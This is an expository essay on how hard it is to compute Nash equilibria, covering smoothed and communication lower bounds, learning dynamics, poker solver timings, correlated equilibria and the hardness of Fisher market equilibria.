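A hardness theorem concerns the worst games, which may be so contrived that nobody plays them. Random games are often easy. Suppose two players have n actions each and all the payoffs are independent random numbers. Each of the n² cells has a 1/n chance of holding player 1's best reply to its column and a 1/n chance of holding player 2's best reply to its row. On average, one cell holds both, and the probability that at least one such cell exists approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows. Such a cell is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and a program can find it by checking every cell.

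Real games are not random tables either. Smoothed analysis falls between worst-case and random analysis. It takes the worst possible game, changes every payoff by a small random amount and measures how hard the new game is to solve. Chen and colleagues showed that two-player games remain hard when this noise shrinks as the game grows, but conjectured that noise of constant size would make them easy. In *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020) proved that finding an exact equilibrium remains PPAD-hard, under randomised reductions, even with noise of some constant size.

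Their proof averages out the noise by replacing each action of a hard game with a block of many copies. The original payoffs are the same throughout a block, but the noise differs from copy to copy, so it cancels out if the players spread their probability over many copies. The players might settle on a few copies where the noise suits them both. To prevent this, the construction adds a random zero-sum game, in which a cell that is unusually good for one player is unusually bad for the other. With high probability, every equilibrium is then spread over many copies, and adding up the probability in each block gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

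The proof turns a game with b actions into one with b¹⁰⁰, so ten actions become 10¹⁰⁰. More importantly, the theorem covers only exact equilibria and approximate ones whose slack shrinks as the game grows. At a constant slack, the sampling algorithm still solves the noisy game in quasi-polynomial time. The theorem therefore refutes the idea that hard two-player games are isolated exceptions, but it has little bearing on players who ignore small gains.

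In many-player games, constant hardness implies that finding approximate equilibria stays hard when small random noise is added to the payoffs, by the same argument Chen and colleagues used for two players. An algorithm that could usually find 0.29-equilibria of two-action graphical games after random noise of up to 0.1 in every payoff would also find 0.49-equilibria of the original games, which is PPAD-hard.

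Some games close to a hard one are easy because, as Boodaghians and colleagues point out, a tiny change in the payoffs could encode an equilibrium in their later digits. They also cite a result that equilibria are easy to find when small changes in the payoffs don't move them. This is some comfort for economists, who rarely know payoffs exactly and so have most use for such equilibria.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on PPAD

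The argument so far assumes that PPAD is hard, which might be false. Other lower bounds don't need this assumption, because they count pieces of information instead of steps of computation.

Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, studied games with n players and two actions each, whose payoff tables have 2ⁿ cells. An algorithm may look up one cell at a time and compute for any length of time between queries. For ε = 1/14,000,000, it needs at least about 2^(n/22,170) queries to find a well-supported ε-equilibrium, even if it uses randomness and often fails. This bound grows exponentially with n, but so slowly that it is only about two queries for 22,170 players. It rises to roughly 2^(n/6) when each player has 3,609 actions. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved a nearly exponential bound for ordinary ε-equilibria.

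These bounds don't carry over to games with short descriptions, such as polymatrix games. Babichenko cites a theorem by Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth that a polynomial number of queries is enough for those games, although computing an equilibrium from the answers may take a very long time. The evidence that equilibria of polymatrix games are hard to find is therefore PPAD-hardness rather than the query bounds.

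Real players usually know their own payoffs but not everyone else's, so communication complexity fits them better than a model in which they look up cells one by one. In this model, Alice knows her whole payoff table and Bob knows his, both have unlimited computing power, and only the bits they exchange count. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that, for some constant ε, two players with N actions each must exchange at least Nᶜ bits to find an ε-equilibrium, where c is a small positive constant. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised this bound to N^(2−o(1)), which is almost as much as sending an entire payoff table.

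Only finding the equilibrium is hard. An ε-equilibrium with small supports takes only about (log N)² bits to describe, and to check a proposed one, Alice and Bob each need just one bit to report whether they could gain more than ε by switching strategies. For N = 1,000,000 actions, (log₂ N)² is about 400, while N² is 10¹².

Babichenko and Rubinstein hide the equilibrium by dividing the arrows of an End-of-Line graph between the players. For each node, Alice has long lists of bits and Bob has a position in each list, so neither alone can tell where the arrows go. The game rewards Bob for naming the right positions and Alice for naming the bits she finds there. Near an equilibrium, both answer correctly with high probability, so their strategies reveal the end of a path.

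### What this means for learning

Suppose Alice and Bob play the same game repeatedly, and each chooses actions using only their own payoffs and what both have done before. Game theorists call such a process uncoupled. The term covers almost any way people might learn from experience without knowing what the others want.

In a two-player game with N actions each, a round of play reveals only two actions, or about 2 log₂ N bits. A learning process that lasts T rounds therefore communicates about 2T log₂ N bits, so the lower bound on communication also limits how few rounds it can take. Whatever rules the players follow, some of these games require about N² rounds to reach an approximate equilibrium, up to a factor of N^(o(1)). With n players and two actions each, the number of rounds is exponential in n, even if a small constant fraction of the players may end up far from a best response.

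Some uncoupled processes eventually reach approximate equilibria, but the ones Babichenko and Rubinstein describe amount to exhaustive search, in which a player who notices a better option switches to a randomly chosen action. Göös and Rubinstein require only that a plausible process be uncoupled and much faster than exhaustive search. Because these requirements are weak, an impossibility result based on them is more convincing.

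The result means that two players can't do much better than learn each other's complete payoffs. With ten actions per player, each has only 100 payoffs to learn. The bound matters more in games like poker, where an action is a complete plan for every possible hand, so the number of actions N is astronomically large.

How much players must communicate also depends on ε. Goldberg and Pastink (2013), in *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, showed that a number of bits polynomial in log N is enough for ε of about 0.438, and Göös and Rubinstein cite a later improvement to 0.382. Players can guarantee ε = 3/4 without communicating.

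### Zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games escape all of these difficulties. Let aᵢⱼ be what Alice wins from Bob when she plays i and he plays j. She can find her equilibrium strategy x by making v as large as possible, subject to

v ≤ Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ for every action j of Bob's.

This is a linear program, and v is the amount she can guarantee herself. A similar program gives Bob's strategy.

People don't solve linear programs in their heads, so in his lectures Roughgarden looks for a learning process that works as well. In fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to the opponent's past frequencies. This converges in zero-sum games, though possibly very slowly. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum game with three actions per player in which it never reaches an equilibrium. Smooth fictitious play responds less abruptly, giving each action a probability proportional to e^(ηπ),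 where π is the action's average payoff against the opponent's past play and η grows like the square root of the number of rounds. In a zero-sum game with n actions per player, the players' average strategies form an ε-equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to (log n)/ε².

The reason is that each player has little regret, meaning that no single action would have earned them much more over the whole period. Suppose both regrets are at most ε/2, and let v be Alice's average winnings. No action of hers earns more than v + ε/2 against Bob's average strategy, and no action of Bob's would have kept her average winnings below v − ε/2. If both play their average strategies, Alice therefore gets at least v − ε/2 and can gain at most ε by switching. The same argument applies to Bob, but it fails outside zero-sum games, where Bob's small regret does not limit how badly Alice can do.

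### Three-player poker

Three-player poker is outside the easy class. In *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) tested a solver on three-player Kuhn poker, which has a four-card deck and one round of betting with one-chip bets. The solver treats the equilibrium conditions as quadratic constraints and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Ganzfried also ran the quantal-response method from the Gambit software, which follows a path of increasingly accurate approximations to an equilibrium.

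| | Reduced game | Full game |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in the game tree | 415 | 601 |
| Ganzfried's solver | 2.47 seconds | No solution in 24 hours |
| Gambit's quantal-response method | 43 seconds | 2 minutes 34 seconds |

The reduced game leaves out moves that are clearly bad, such as folding an ace. In that game, no player could gain more than 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ chips by deviating from the strategy profile that Ganzfried's solver found, or about 0.00002 chips by deviating from the one Gambit found.

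These times are consistent with the hardness theorems, which don't rule out fast solutions of small games. They also rise quickly with the size of the game. Restoring 186 positions increased the running time of Ganzfried's solver from a few seconds to more than a day. On random three-player games, its average time rose from 0.06 seconds with three actions per player to 7 seconds with six, although Ganzfried notes that newer methods are faster.

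For large games, the usual choice is a learning method that isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium with three players. One such method, counterfactual regret minimisation, found a profile for three-player Kuhn poker in which no player could gain more than 0.0045 chips by changing strategy alone. Players can lose up to two chips or win up to four, so this is less than 0.1% of the range. An analyst can run such a method and then check how much any player could still gain, so it can give a good answer in a particular game even without a guarantee.

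Evidence from human players is more limited. Hardesty reports that professionals stay close to the approximate equilibria that researchers have computed for two-player poker, but don't seem to have found one for three players. This fits the theory, but many professionals have read books on game theory, so they may have learned the two-player strategies instead of discovering them. A professional's full strategy in a three-player game is also hard to describe, let alone test.

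### A different kind of equilibrium

If Nash equilibria are too hard to find, perhaps economists should predict something else. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, treats correlated equilibrium as the main candidate. A device draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately recommends to each player their part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying their recommendation when the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

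In the restaurant game, Alice and Bob could toss a fair coin to decide where they both eat. Neither wants to go elsewhere alone, and each expects a payoff of 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

Correlated equilibria are easier to find because the conditions are linear. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the device recommends a to Alice and b to Bob. Alice has no reason to replace a with a′ if

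Σ_b p(a, b) × (u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)) ≥ 0.

The equations for a correlated equilibrium have one unknown for each cell of the table, and they never multiply two unknowns together. This is also true with three or more players, so irrational probabilities are never necessary. Even Gambit's √601 game has a correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are all fractions, and a linear program with eight unknowns can find it.

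Learning is easier as well. If all players have little regret, the combinations of actions they play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by committing to a single action before hearing the recommendation. Göös and Rubinstein compare the three concepts for two players with N actions each, at a constant ε:

| Concept | Cells to look up | Bits to exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | At least N^(2−o(1)) | At least N^(2−o(1)) |
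| Correlated | At least about N | At most about N log N |
| Coarse correlated | About N, up to logarithmic factors | At most a power of log N |

The gap is even wider with many players. Babichenko notes that randomised learning methods find approximate correlated equilibria with a number of queries polynomial in the number of players, which covers only a tiny part of the payoff table.

Correlated equilibrium removes the computational objection, but it needs an extra assumption and makes a weaker prediction. Something has to coordinate the players, such as a traffic light, a mediator or a shared history of play, and two strangers who meet once may have nothing of the kind. When the coordination comes from learning, the prediction is about how often outcomes occur over many rounds, not what happens in any one round. There are also more correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria, which makes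 the problem of multiple equilibria worse. In the restaurant game, the players can coordinate using a coin with any bias, so the concept doesn't predict how often Alice gets Italian food.

### Markets with nearly satisfied buyers

The same questions arise for equilibrium prices in markets. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets divide a fixed supply of goods. At a competitive equilibrium, every good sells out and every buyer gets the best bundle they can afford. A fast algorithm can find an equilibrium if each good adds to a buyer's utility in proportion to its amount. The problem is PPAD-complete if extra units of a good can be worth less than the first ones.

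Earlier hardness results at a constant error allowed supply and demand to differ slightly but still required every buyer to get an optimal bundle. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles and the Need for a PCP* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the other condition, requiring only that each buyer get at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best utility they can afford. This is closer to players who ignore small gains, and it doesn't require anyone to dispose of unsold goods.

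They proved that, for some constant δ > 0, finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds. OpenAI later proved the conjecture. The result holds even if all buyers have the same budget, each good's value to a buyer rises in proportion to the amount up to a cap, and supply and demand may differ by any constant fraction of a good's supply below 1/9. The problem is easy at δ = 1/2, because an algorithm can maximise the product of the buyers' utilities, and suitable prices then give every buyer at least half of the best utility they can afford.

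Deligkas and colleagues also proved a converse, that hardness at a constant δ in a broad class of markets that includes theirs would imply the conjecture. The two are connected because a buyer who needs only 99% of the best utility can waste a little money on useless goods. If many buyers waste money on the same few goods, the prices of those goods can become meaningless, much as a few gates in a circuit can fail. When the rules forbid buyers from spending on goods that are useless to them, the problem can be proved PPAD-hard at a constant δ without the PCP theorem.

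Business schools assign students to classes using a kind of approximate market equilibrium that is hard to find in the worst case. Rubinstein's theorem for circuits implies that finding a certain approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for goods that can't be divided, such as places in a class, when buyers have nearly equal budgets.
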